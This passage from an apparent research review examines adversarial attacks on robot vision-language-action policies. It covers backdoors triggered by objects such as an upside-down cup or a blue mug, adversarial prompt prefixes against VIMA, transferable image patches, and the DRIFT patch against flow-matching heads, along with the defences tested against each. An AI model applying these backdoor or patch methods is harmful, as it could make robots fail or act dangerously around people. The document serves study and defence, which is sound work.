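where v is the direction of correction that the network has learned. Normal training aims v at a − ε, the straight path from the noise to the correct chunk a. When the trigger is in view, FlowHijack's training aims v at a* − ε instead, where a* is the attacker's chunk, but only in the early part of the process. The early steps set the rough direction of the movement, and π0's ordinary training also samples them more often. A further training term keeps the size of v close to normal, so that the resulting movement isn't suspiciously fast.

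An and colleagues argue that the remaining steps amplify the early error, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. If only one chunk a is correct, the ideal direction at any later point is (a − x)/(1 − τ), which leads back to a however wrong the early steps were. For the error to persist, the later steps must go wrong too. Perhaps several movements are plausible in the scene and the early steps select one of them, or training on the early steps also changes what the network does later.

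The attack works with subtle triggers, such as a cup turned upside down. In the version that adds a small constant offset to the robot's actions, attack success ranged from 64.4% on the Long suite to 100% on Goal, and average clean success stayed at about 94%. An upright cup or one lying on its side activated the backdoor only about 10% of the time, so an acceptance test with cups on the table could easily miss it. BadVLA's method, adapted to π0, reached only 11.2% attack success on Goal with the same upside-down cup. An and colleagues suggest that a pretrained backbone treats upright and inverted cups as similar, which makes their internal vectors hard to separate.

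The paper defines attack success rate as the share of tasks that fail with the trigger present. Yet a version of the policy trained without the backdoor term has an attack success rate of 0% on the Long suite, where it fails about 16% of tasks even without a trigger. The reported rate evidently excludes ordinary failures in some way.

### Does the owner's fine-tuning remove it?

Owners often fine-tune a public model on their own clean recordings, and this might overwrite a backdoor, but results for BadVLA conflict. In the original BadVLA tests, attack success was still between 71.2% and 100% after fine-tuning on a different LIBERO suite. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a BadVLA model on clean data, average attack success was only 31.7%. They say BadVLA depends on the attacker influencing the later fine-tuning. If the perception part was frozen in the original tests, that would explain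 the difference, since the backdoor is stored there.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues designed their attack, INFUSE, to survive fine-tuning by the model's eventual owner. They fine-tuned clean models on several tasks and found that the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the layer that processes the robot's state. They then trained a backdoor into only the stable parts, with a blue mug as the trigger, and fine-tuned the model as an owner might. After this fine-tuning, the attack's average success rate on OpenVLA was 95.3%. It was 42.2% when they trained the backdoor into the whole model, and 10.8% when they used only the parts that change a lot.

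INFUSE and SilentDrift compromise a policy in two different ways. The table gives averages over the LIBERO suites. SilentDrift's triggered rates are calculated from its published clean and attack success rates.

| | SilentDrift on π0 | INFUSE on OpenVLA | INFUSE on π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | training recordings | whole base model | whole base model |
| Poisoned demonstrations | 2%, or one per task | no outside limit, as the attacker trains the model | no outside limit |
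| Clean fine-tuning before the test | no | yes | yes |
| Clean success, unaltered policy | 93.2% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Clean success, backdoored policy | 92.4% | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| Success with the trigger in view | 6.7% | 3.1% | 8.2% |

A careful owner could notice the six-point loss of clean success on π0.5 if they had an unaltered model for comparison. INFUSE also worked on a real Franka arm, lowering success from 28.3% to 5.3% when the mug was present. This shows that the backdoor transfers to hardware, but the unaltered policy completed only 29.3% of these tasks, so the test doesn't show how the backdoor would affect a reliable robot.

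FlowHijack falls between these extremes. After 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the success rate of the version that forces the arm into a fixed pose fell from 100% to 67.7% on Goal and from 73.3% to 55.6% on Spatial. Clean fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable remedy, even for owners who have the resources to do it.

### What an owner can do without retraining

The easiest precaution is to check where the weights came from. Comparing a downloaded file's cryptographic fingerprint with the publisher's shows whether anyone altered the file on the way. This does not protect against INFUSE, where the publisher's own version contains the backdoor. One check may also not be enough if an attacker can flip bits later, so the owner should protect the machine that runs the model and repeat the check.

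An owner can also ask the supplier who recorded the demonstrations and how they were reviewed. Inspecting a random sample offers limited reassurance. To have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned demonstration, a reviewer needs about 150 recordings if 2% are poisoned, and nearly 1,000 if 0.31% are. The reviewer must then recognise it, which is easy if a gripper opens in mid-air but harder if the sign is a smooth drift. Li and colleagues describe an attack called Clean-Action that uses brief pauses and leaves the action labels unchanged.

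Zhou, Wei and colleagues recommend auditing models before release and suggest looking for parts of a model that change unusually little during fine-tuning. The second idea seems weak against INFUSE, which uses parts that barely change even in clean models. There seem to be no experiments that measure how often origin checks catch a poisoned robot policy.

There is more evidence on screening inputs. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tested several measures against BadVLA on OpenVLA. These are averages over the LIBERO suites:

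| Defence | Success without trigger | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 96.0% | 0% |
| Added image noise | 94.3% | 0% |
| Resetting 20% of the model's modules | 96.4% | 0.1% |
| TrustVLA | 97.0% | 90.2% |

Compression and noise probably fail because the trigger remains recognisable. They also did little against INFUSE. In tests by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, the attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time after strong compression.

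TrustVLA monitors the model's internal uncertainty about each part of the image and compares it with values from a few clean runs. When the pattern looks abnormal, it searches for a small region that receives unusual attention in the later layers. It temporarily covers that region, and if the uncertainty returns to normal, it fills the region in from the surroundings and lets the policy continue. If no region passes this test, it reports a fault. The owner needs access to the model's activations but does not need poisoned examples or retraining.

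This is a very good result, but it was obtained in simulation, against a backdoor that Fu, Guo and colleagues studied while designing the defence. They don't guarantee recovery against adaptive attackers or when the trigger can't be separated from the task's own objects. The method also has no image region to repair if the trigger is the robot's starting position. Other detectors may be more fragile. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) found that one standard anomaly detector caught 96% to 98% of earlier backdoors but only 1% to 18% of newer, more selective ones.

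Limiting a robot's actions doesn't require finding the backdoor's trigger. An and colleagues tested a filter that rejects movements ending more than ten centimetres from the task's target. It lowered attack success from 100% to 17.8% when the backdoor forced the arm into a fixed pose, but only to 82.2% when the backdoor added a small offset. The filter also needs the correct target's location, which is difficult to determine when a robot accepts open-ended requests. Limits on speed, force and reach can reduce the harm even if the task fails.

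## Does separating the prompt encoder from the action layers protect a policy?

VIMA encodes its prompt with one network and chooses its actions with others, whereas most VLAs process the instruction and camera images together in a shared backbone. There is little direct evidence on whether this separation protects a policy, and most of it suggests that it does not. In 2024, researchers found a line of nonsense text that made VIMA fail far more often. Later work suggests that an encoder changed little from its public version retains weaknesses that an attacker can study in advance.

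### What separation could do

A separate encoder can preserve language skills that robot training would otherwise erode, which matters for VIMA because its training prompts follow only 13 templates. Jiang and colleagues credit the mostly frozen T5 encoder for the policy's tolerance of damaged prompts. VIMA completed 80.8% of runs with randomly masked words and 78.2% with swapped words, compared with 81.5% with undamaged prompts. Their explanation is hard to check because they did not compare a mostly frozen encoder with a fully trainable one. They did vary the encoder's size from 30 million to 368 million parameters, which changed success with undamaged prompts at the easiest level by less than three percentage points.

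The controller also receives the prompt only through cross-attention. Jiang and colleagues compared this with a version that joins the prompt and the history into one sequence. Large models of both types did about equally well, but cross-attention did better in small models and on new tasks, perhaps because it keeps the controller focused on the prompt. If so, that focus could also help an attacker who has written part of the prompt.

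The connection is also wider than it sounds. In the largest VIMA, every prompt token contributes a vector of 768 numbers, and the controller consults all of them in each of its 11 blocks. If s is the match score of a prompt vector, text that an attacker adds receives this share of the attention:

share = Σ_added exp(s) / (Σ_added exp(s) + Σ_original exp(s))

If a prompt has 10 original tokens and 25 added ones, and all have equal attention scores, the added text gets 25/35 of the attention, or about 71%. In practice, random text does VIMA little harm, so the model evidently learned during training to give irrelevant words low scores. An attacker therefore has to find words that score highly, or words that change the original prompt's vectors inside T5, where every token can influence every other.

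VIMA's discretised output also offers some protection. The robot uses the bin with the highest score, so a disturbance has no effect unless it makes a different bin score highest. But that bin can be far from the original one. To make VIMA pick up the wrong object, an attacker usually has to shift the chosen position by many one-centimetre bins, and rounding to the nearest centimetre does not correct an error that large. OpenVLA also outputs bins, and it still failed every simulated task with a UADA patch in view.

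None of this breaks the chain from prompt to action. Robot training fits the controller to the vectors that T5 produces for normal prompts, and gives it no practice with vectors chosen to mislead it. If a small change in the prompt's encoding is Δe, the controller's output changes by roughly

J Δe

where J is the matrix of the controller's derivatives with respect to the encoding. Freezing the encoder does nothing to make J small. An attacker with the weights can calculate J and search for text whose Δe lies in a direction that the controller amplifies.

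### A nonsense prefix for VIMA

*Rethinking the Intermediate Features in Adversarial Attacks*, from 2024, describes such a search. The attacker has VIMA's weights and wants a prefix that makes the robot fail whatever prompt follows it. Starting from random tokens, the search uses gradients to shortlist replacements, tries some of them, and keeps the most damaging one. The team ran the search on a single demonstration of putting an object into a container, then tested the resulting prefix on 13 tasks at the easiest level of VIMA-Bench, with 150 runs per task and three random seeds. In one run, the robot should have put a yellow square into a bowl but picked up a red object instead.

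The table gives failure rates with 25 added tokens for six of the tasks and the average across all 13. The no-attack column comes from Jiang and colleagues' published results for the same model and tasks.

| Task | No attack | Random text | Best earlier method | New prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object into a container | 0% | 0.7% | 53.8% | 81.8% |
| Gather objects of the same shape | 3.0% | 7.8% | 88.9% | 98.4% |
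| Rotate an object | 0.5% | 0.4% | 80.2% | 63.8% |
| Rearrange objects to match a picture | 0% | 28.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Sweep objects without crossing a line | 7.0% | 5.6% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Twist | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 18.5% | 20.8% | 39.6% | 47.1% |

The team reports these failure rates as attack success rates, which is misleading on tasks that VIMA usually fails anyway. In Twist, where the robot has to work out an angle of rotation from example pictures, random text has an attack success rate of about 85%, but VIMA fails 82% of runs without any attack. The prefix lowered VIMA's average success rate by 28.6 points, or about 35% of the runs it would have completed. This drop is an estimate, because the runs without an attack come from a different study.

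The damage also varies widely between tasks. Four tasks account for about nine tenths of the prefix's net advantage over random text: the first three in the table and one in which the robot moves objects with a given texture. When the robot had to match a picture, the prefix did less harm than random text. The prefix is "universal" in that an attacker can put it in front of any prompt, but it doesn't work on every task.

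### Aiming in front of the discretised output

According to the team, earlier attacks did worse because they aimed at VIMA's final output, where discretisation absorbs small changes. The new attack aims one stage earlier, at the vector that the controller passes to the action decoder. It looks for a prefix q that maximises

‖D_c(E(q + p), h) − D_c(E(p), h)‖²

where q + p is the prompt with the prefix in front. The full version also tries to change the features in the controller's self-attention layers. A comparison of several targets gives these average attack success rates:

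| What the search tries to change | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 48 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 19% | 34% | 51% |
| Controller's output vector | 29% | 51% | 53% |
| Controller's output and cross-attention features | 33% | 41% | 56% |
| Controller's output and self-attention features | 34% | 47% | 69% |

Targeting the controller's output helped the attack a great deal when the prefix had 25 tokens, but hardly at all when it had 48. Discretisation therefore seems to make a harmful prefix harder to find, but doesn't stop a long one from working.

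The way scores become probabilities may explain this. If VIMA gives a bin the probability P, the slope of P with respect to that bin's score is

P(1 − P)

If P is the probability the model assigns to an output, P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when P is 0.99. When the model is confident, its final output therefore gives the search almost no guidance about which token to change, but the vector one stage earlier still does. This protection, called gradient masking, is fragile because the attacker can target a different layer or search without gradients.

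The self-attention features raised the result from 53% to 69% with a 48-token prefix but lowered it from 51% to 47% with a 25-token prefix. The team argues that a small change in self-attention can spread and grow through later layers. A longer prefix may give the search enough freedom to cause that change and still move the final vector, though this is conjecture. The cross-attention features, which come from the connection between prompt and controller, added only three points with 48 tokens, so that connection doesn't look like VIMA's weakest point, at least for this search.

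All of these attacks target the same discretised model, so their results don't show how much discretisation protects it. Measuring that would require a comparison with a second VIMA trained on the same data to output continuous positions.

The team also tried its prefixes on a smaller VIMA with 92 million parameters. The 10-token attack succeeded 52.2% of the time on this model, compared with 33.8% on the larger model used to find the prefixes. The team suggests that smaller models are easier to disturb. Ordinary failures can't explain the gap, since the smaller model's normal success rate is only about two points lower. Both models use a T5 encoder of the same size, frozen except for its last two layers, and this shared part probably helps the prefixes transfer. If so, freezing the encoder helps attackers, because anyone can download T5.

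These experiments took place only in simulation, and a person reading the prompt would notice the prefix at once.

### Patches made on a public ancestor

A pretrained vision encoder creates a similar vulnerability. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made patches using the public VLM from which a policy was derived, without querying the policy or seeing its weights. The attacker also needs images and instructions typical of the robot's tasks.

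In these VLMs, a small network called a projector turns the vision encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. The attack searches for a pattern that moves these projected vectors away from their clean values across the whole image, including places the patch doesn't cover. In the language model's middle layers, it also weakens traces of the relevant object, its attributes and its location. Pang and colleagues find these traces by comparing the image vectors in those layers with the vectors the model uses to output the corresponding words.

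OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend from a VLM called Prismatic-7B, and π0.5 descends from PaliGemma-3B. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO with patches covering 5% of the image:

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Plain grey | 48.2% | 74.4% | 94.4% |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 67.6% | 94.6% |
| Made on the policy's ancestor | 33.2% | 46.0% | 93.6% |

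Random noise alone causes more than half of OpenVLA's loss. Pang and colleagues placed the patches randomly, so some presumably covered things the robot needed to see. That would also explain why UniVLA lost 25 points to noise here but almost none in the VLA-Hijack tests. The computed pattern itself accounts for about 16 points of OpenVLA's loss and about 22 of UniVLA's. Patches computed from photographs of real robots worked about as well in the simulator as those computed from simulator images, so the attacker doesn't need pictures of the robot's own surroundings.

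Pang and colleagues also attacked OpenVLA with patches made on two VLMs that OpenVLA was not built from. OpenVLA's vision encoder combines SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, and DINOv2, which is good at encoding shape and depth.

| Where the patch was made | Language model | Vision encoder | OpenVLA's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | same family as OpenVLA's | same as OpenVLA's | 33.2% |
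| LLaVA-1.5-7B | same family as OpenVLA's | different | 43.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B | different | SigLIP only | 48.7% |
| Random noise | – | – | 49.0% |

Patches made on a model with OpenVLA's language model but a different vision encoder reduced OpenVLA's performance by about five points more than noise did. The difference rose to almost 16 points when the model shared the vision encoder too. Sharing a vision encoder therefore seems to matter more than sharing a language model, but the comparison is incomplete because no model combined OpenVLA's full vision encoder with a different language model. PaliGemma shares one of OpenVLA's two vision networks, and its patches did no better than noise.

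The attack had almost no effect on π0.5. Pang and colleagues give two possible reasons. Training updated a large share of PaliGemma's weights, so π0.5's internal vectors may no longer match PaliGemma's, or flow matching may smooth out the disturbance before it reaches the arm. π0.5 differs from OpenVLA in both respects, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The first explanation also relies on the number of weights updated, but a weight can be updated many times without changing much.

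π0.5 is also vulnerable to patches made on models other than its ancestor, PaliGemma. A UADA patch made on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor, lowered π0.5's success rate to 82.9%, a much larger drop than any PaliGemma patch caused. Tex3D textures computed with π0.5's own weights made it fail about 70% of tasks. Its resistance to PaliGemma patches therefore doesn't show how well it would withstand an attacker with better access.

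Keeping secret which VLM a policy was built from would help, as Pang and colleagues point out, but an attacker could try several popular ones. The overlap is also useful to testers, who could use one set of patches made on a VLM to test every policy built from it.

### Frozen or rewritten encoders

If robot training makes a pretrained encoder harder to attack through its original version by changing it, an owner might want training to change it as much as possible. But the encoder would then lose the general skills that made the owner want a pretrained one.

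*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) measured some of this loss by comparing how well Prismatic and OpenVLA recognise signs and symbols. Accuracy fell from 48% with Prismatic to 29% with OpenVLA for traffic signs, and from 62% to 24% for public information signs, but stayed at 69% for colours. Robot training data presumably contains many coloured objects but few signs. Part of the drop may come from the test, which let Prismatic answer in words but required OpenVLA to put a carrot on the right board.

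Robot training seems to have changed OpenVLA enough that it can no longer recognise much of what Prismatic could, but not enough to make patches designed on Prismatic harmless.

Freezing the vision encoder is the obvious way to preserve its skills, but results differ wildly. When Kachaev and colleagues adapted OpenVLA to a new simulated setting with a frozen vision encoder, it completed only 1% to 5% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 23% to 81% after ordinary fine-tuning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, tried the same with MiniVLA-OFT, a smaller relative of OpenVLA:

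| Frozen part | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| Both vision networks | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP only | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| Language model | 0% | 1.2% |

In MiniVLA-OFT, freezing the vision encoder helped, but freezing the language model was disastrous. Kachaev and colleagues attribute their own failure with a frozen vision encoder to a mismatch between fixed image features and changing action layers, but the same mismatch should have harmed MiniVLA-OFT. The two teams used different models, data and training methods, and Kachaev and colleagues started from a policy that already had robot training, so the cause is unclear. Huang and colleagues also found that freezing the early language layers helped on one benchmark and ruined the policy on another.

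Both teams prefer to let the model change while holding it near a reference. Kachaev and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

loss = action error − λ × average similarity(u, z)

Here u is the policy's vector for one part of the image, z is the matching vector from a frozen vision model called the teacher, and λ sets how strongly u is pulled towards z. This method improved OpenVLA's results in 12 of 13 tests with unfamiliar conditions. With reworded instructions, for example, success rose from 74% to 83%. The method worked better on the backbone's middle layers than on the vision encoder, which suggests that the harmful changes occur mainly where the model combines images with language. Huang and colleagues instead pull the weights back towards their pretrained values, strongly in the early vision layers and more weakly in the later language layers.

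Neither team attacked its policies. A policy that stays close to a public model might have image vectors that change less under a patch, but it might also give the attacker a better stand-in for its encoder. Success on unfamiliar objects doesn't establish which effect is larger. Xu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by retraining their encoder specifically to resist patches.

### Where reworded instructions go wrong

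A frozen language model may preserve a word's meaning even if the rest of the policy can't use it. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, studied this in GR00T N1.7, which, like GR00T N1, has a separate action network. For LIBERO, GR00T N1.7's builders froze the VLM and trained only the action network and the connector, a small network that mixes the VLM's output vectors before they reach the action network.

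The experiment uses two tasks in the same scene. The robot must take either the bowl on the stove or the bowl on the wooden cabinet, and only the landmark's name indicates which. Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced this name with made-up words and with five synonyms per task that were absent from the training instructions, such as "hotplate" or "sideboard".

| | Stove | Cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Original word: completes the task | 98% | 100% |
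| Synonym: approaches the right bowl | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Synonym: completes the task | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Made-up word: approaches the right bowl | 0% | 2.7% |

The policy uses the meaning of the synonyms, because made-up words almost never lead it to the right bowl. It still often fails to finish the task, but in the 81 failures with cabinet synonyms, the gripper approached the right bowl 54 times and never approached the wrong one. The full VLM from which GR00T's language part derives understood the wording almost perfectly when asked directly, so the failures don't seem to come from not knowing the synonyms.

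To find where a word takes effect, Kurihara and Sunamoto swapped internal vectors while the robot was acting. Before the connector, replacing only the landmark's vectors with those of the other landmark sent the robot to the other bowl in all 50 runs of each task. After the connector, the same swap worked in no runs of one task and only one run of the other. Swaps there usually changed the robot's choice of bowl only if they covered at least two of three groups of vectors: the landmark, the rest of the instruction and the image.

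The connector evidently spreads the effect of one word over the whole sequence, including the positions that held image vectors, so it is not a narrow channel that a defender could easily inspect. An attacker who controls one word before the connector may be able to change the robot's choice, which fits Puthumanaillam and colleagues' finding that one misspelled destination can redirect π0.5. Cleaning only that word's position after the connector would probably not stop the attack, because the word's effect would already have reached other positions.

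Kurihara and Sunamoto recovered most of the lost performance with a little extra training. They fine-tuned the policy on instructions with a few alternative landmark names, then tested it on cabinet synonyms it had not been trained on. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Change to the policy | Cabinet tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the original instructions | 61.5–65.0% |
| Fine-tuning on varied landmark names | 98.5–100% |
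| The same, but training only the connector | 98.5–99.0% |
| Copying only the repaired connector into the first policy | 98.0–98.5% |
| Copying everything the repair changed except the connector | 87.5–91.0% |

The connector can be copied into another policy without further training that policy, so it is a small example of a ready-made weight update. But both policies came from the same checkpoint, and the test used ordinary synonyms, not attacks. Fine-tuning also had an unwelcome side effect, which was that the policy tended to drift towards the cabinet's bowl when it couldn't read the landmark.

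The repair doesn't prove that the connector caused the failures, because copying the other parts achieved much of the same gain. Restoring the original word's vectors before the connector also raised completion from 63% to 98% for the five worst synonyms, so the fault could lie in the vectors from the frozen VLM. Kurihara and Sunamoto don't settle where the failures originate, and their evidence covers one policy and one pair of tasks.

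### The comparison that is missing

Nobody seems to have attacked two policies that differ only in whether they separate the prompt encoder from the action layers. VIMA and OpenVLA differ in their prompts, cameras, actions, training data and size, so comparing their failure rates can't isolate the effect of separation. Jiang and colleagues came close when they trained VIMA with and without cross-attention on the same object vectors, but they compared only performance without attacks.

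A proper experiment would train matched policies on the same data, varying three choices independently: a separate or shared encoder, frozen or trainable pretrained weights, and discrete or continuous actions. That makes eight policies, each trained several times to account for random variation between runs. Testers would then compute new attacks on each policy through its prompt and through its cameras, and also transfer attacks from the public model the policies were built from. Small models in simulation would be enough for a first answer.

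## Do the action head and the reasoning step change how vulnerable a policy is?

Policies that generate actions by flow matching, such as π0 and π0.5, seemed less vulnerable in early tests than policies that output actions as tokens. Most of that advantage disappears when the attacker has the policy's weights and designs the attack around flow matching. Researchers know less about policies that reason before they act. In one comparison of three policies, the one that reasons in a hidden loop performed far worse under camera noise that hardly affected the other two, but the loop may not be the cause.

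### Seventeen ordinary disturbances

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO under 17 disturbances, including noise in the motor commands, dead pixels, a rotated camera image, a push on the arm and reworded instructions. The paper did not search for the most harmful version of each disturbance, so the results are better evidence about reliability than about security. The first four rows of the table average the published success rates for single disturbances.

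| What the disturbance affects | Number of disturbances | OpenVLA | π0 | π0 after RobustVLA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | 5 | 17.7% | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Camera images | 6 | 29.7% | 62.6% | 90.0% |
| Surroundings | 3 | 50.6% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Instructions | 3 | 55.4% | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| All | 17 | 34.4% | 62.6% | 76.6% |

π0 is about 28 points ahead of OpenVLA, but it also completes more tasks when nothing is wrong: 96.0% here, compared with about 76% for OpenVLA in other LIBERO tests. As a share of those clean successes, π0 kept about 65% and OpenVLA about 45%. The two policies also differ in their VLM, their cameras and their training. π0-FAST makes a better comparison because it has the same VLM as π0 but outputs tokens. π0 beat it by only 5.1 points, although the gap widened as the noise increased. The action head therefore probably accounts for a small part of π0's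 lead over OpenVLA.

Guo and colleagues call actions the most fragile part of these policies. Adding a constant offset of 0.03 to every motor command, on a scale from −1 to 1, lowered π0's success to 23.0%. Random noise of up to 0.04 in either direction lowered it only to 63.5%, presumably because random errors partly cancel. These disturbances enter after the action head, so no head could remove them. The policy can correct their effects only once it receives a new image. It is also hard to compare the fragility of actions and images, because a 5% error in a motor command is not comparable to a 5% error in pixel brightness.

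RobustVLA also proposes a defence of the same name, which fine-tunes the policy. It finds the small error in each demonstrated action that most increases the flow-matching loss, then trains the policy on both the original and altered actions. It also trains the policy to give the same actions when images or instructions are disturbed, focusing on whichever disturbance currently does the most harm. Average success rose by 14 points, while clean success fell by only half a point. Most of the gain came on camera images, for which training seems to have included the same kinds of disturbance as the test. Training did not include pushes on the arm, and success under that disturbance rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

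When fine-tuned on 25 demonstrations per task for a real arm, RobustVLA beat π0 by 65.6 points under disturbance. On one task, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success under disturbance from 37.5% to 65.0%, but RobustVLA reached 92.5% with 25. RobustVLA requires retraining the policy, so it isn't an add-on defence. Guo and colleagues did not test it against an optimised patch.

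### How an early error can carry through

A flow-matching head starts with a random action chunk A and corrects it K times:

A(next) = A + (1/K) · v(A, observation)

The network recomputes the correction v at each step, and v also depends on how far along the process is. π0 uses ten steps, so each step moves the chunk by a tenth of v.

A one-dimensional example shows why this could either remove an error or enlarge it. Suppose the action is a single number that starts at a random value of 0.2, the only correct action is +1, and the network is ideal. The ideal correction is again the remaining distance divided by the remaining time, (1 − A) / (1 − τ), where τ is the fraction of the steps already taken. If a patch lowers v by 4 at the first step only, the action ends that step 0.4 too low. Every later correction is then larger than it would have been, which removes the error by the tenth step.

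Suppose instead that the network treats −1 and +1 as equally plausible in this scene. The ideal correction then points towards m, the average of the two weighted by how likely each is at the current value of A:

v = (m − A) / (1 − τ), with m = tanh(τA / (1 − τ)²)

At the start m is zero, so the process hasn't yet settled on either action. As τ grows, m moves towards +1 if A is positive and towards −1 if A is negative. The same disturbance at the first step now has a very different result:

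| | After step 1 | After step 4 | After step 8 | After step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plausible action: remaining error | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Two plausible actions: A without the patch | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two plausible actions: A with the patch | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Two plausible actions: difference | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 2.00 |

The difference shrinks at first, then grows to five times its original size, because the early push moved A to the other side of zero. If only +1 suits the task, the robot fails. A real patch also stays in view throughout, so it can disturb all ten corrections.

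There is some evidence of shrinkage in real policies. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, slightly changed the random starting chunk and measured the effect on the final chunk. The change shrank to between 16% and 38% of its original size in π0, and between 4% and 22% in π0.5. But a patch changes v rather than the starting noise, so these figures don't measure how much of a patch's effect would survive.

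### A patch aimed at the first correction

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that π0 had seemed sturdy because earlier attacks ignored how it builds its actions. Their attack, also called DRIFT, is white-box. It looks for a pattern that maximises

‖v(A₀, patched observation) − v(A₀, observation)‖²

where A₀ is the random starting chunk. The attack therefore targets only the first of the ten corrections. Tae and Lee computed the patch from images of the Spatial suite and used it unchanged on all four LIBERO suites. They digitally pasted it over the gripper in the wrist camera's image, of which it covers about 2%. The larger patches in the table cover about 8%. The figures are attack success rates, and they exclude tasks that fail without a patch.

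| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 3.7% | 6.5% (larger patch) |
| UADA, aimed at the final action | 13.2% | 30.5% (larger patch) |
| EDPA, aimed at the image features | 25.3% (larger patch) | 1.5% (larger patch) |
| DRIFT, aimed at the first correction | 99.8% | 99.3% (larger patch) |

The DRIFT results are very strong, and occlusion explains almost none of them. DRIFT also damages both policies more than Tex3D's textured objects do.

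The averages make the comparison with UADA look clearer than it is. On the Spatial suite, the UADA patches for π0.5 had a mean success rate of 34.7% and a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three attempts. A spread that wide is only possible if one patch spoiled most of the tasks and the other two spoiled few. An attack on the final action can evidently work against flow matching, but it is much less reliable. Tae and Lee also implemented both older attacks themselves, for a wrist-camera patch that neither attack had originally used in this form.

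In five runs that Tae and Lee examined closely, the robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps when the patch was present. Without the patch, it closed the gripper at around step 46, when it had reached the bowl. With the patch, the arm kept moving, but its closest distance to the object averaged about 18 centimetres. The patch also drew the policy's attention away from the task, taking between 28% and 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image. The same area received 1.7% in a clean run.

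Putting the patch on the gripper makes the attacker's work easier because the patch always appears in the same place and at the same angle in the wrist camera's image, unlike a patch on the table. But the attacker would have to get a sticker onto the robot, and Tae and Lee did not print one. Changing lighting or a slightly crooked sticker might weaken the attack.

JPEG compression helped more here than it did against Tex3D. Strong compression lowered DRIFT's success rate to between 0% and 12% on three suites, and to between 16% and 21% on Long. When Tae and Lee designed a new patch to account for the compression, the attack's success rate at one setting rose from 2% to 28.7%. That is still far below 99.8%, so compression may be worth having, though a determined attacker would probably get past it some of the time.

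### Why the first step was enough

One might expect a patch aimed at several corrections to do more harm than a patch aimed at one. Tae and Lee found the opposite on π0:

| Corrections the patch targets | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| First only | 99.8% |
| First three | 77.5% |
| First five | 79.7% |

They explain this by conflicts between gradients. At each correction, the gradient shows how to change the patch's colours to disturb v as much as possible. The gradients for the first and tenth corrections point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so adding them cancels some of the signal. The combined gradient for all ten corrections is only 45% as long as it would be if they all pointed the same way.

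To test this explanation, Tae and Lee removed the conflicting part of each gradient before adding the gradients together. This raised the success rate of patches aimed at the first five corrections from 77% to 100%, which supports the explanation. With all ten, the rate rose only from 14.9% to 30.9%. Cancellation is also slight in the shorter windows, where the combined gradient keeps 94% of its possible length for three corrections and 88% for five. Conflict is probably part of the reason, but it's doubtful that so little cancellation could cause a 20-point loss by itself.

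A patch aimed at any one of the first six corrections made nearly every task fail, while patches aimed at a single later correction had almost no effect. Tae and Lee chose the first because attacking it takes the least computation, since the attacker doesn't have to compute any earlier corrections. The numerical example suggests that late corrections are so resistant because, by step 8, the value of A already determines which action the process will reach, and the image has little influence on it.

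Tae and Lee also gave the policy the patched image at one step and clean images at the others. The disturbance from an early step first shrank, then grew to about three times its size. The example with two plausible actions follows the same pattern, but this doesn't prove π0's errors grow for the same reason. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to use a wider window of early steps, as FlowHijack does, because the network must learn a consistent new behaviour.

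### Borrowed attacks and attackers with the weights

π0.5 fails almost every task under DRIFT, which seems to contradict the finding that patches made on PaliGemma, π0.5's public ancestor, barely affected it. Pang and colleagues suggested that repeated correction smooths out disturbances before they reach the arm, but π0.5 makes these corrections in the same way under DRIFT.

The two results are compatible because the attackers have different information. Pang and colleagues' attacker had to hope that a pattern harmful to PaliGemma would also be harmful to π0.5, while Tae and Lee could compute its effect on π0.5 directly. DRIFT patches themselves transfer badly:

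| Patch made on | Used on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0, small patch | π0.5 | 0.4% |
| π0, larger patch | π0.5 | 8.9% |
| π0.5, larger patch | π0 | 24.7% |

The 8.9% is only slightly above the 6.5% for random colours. Both policies use flow matching and started from PaliGemma, yet a patch that defeats π0 has almost no effect on π0.5. A patch that defeats π0.5 makes π0 fail only about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. This makes it more plausible that π0.5 resisted the PaliGemma patches mainly because training had changed its internal vectors. Smoothing may still help against weak disturbances.

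Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection, but many owners fine-tune a public version of π0 or π0.5. A patch made on the public weights might work much better on a fine-tuned copy than on a different model, but neither study tested this.

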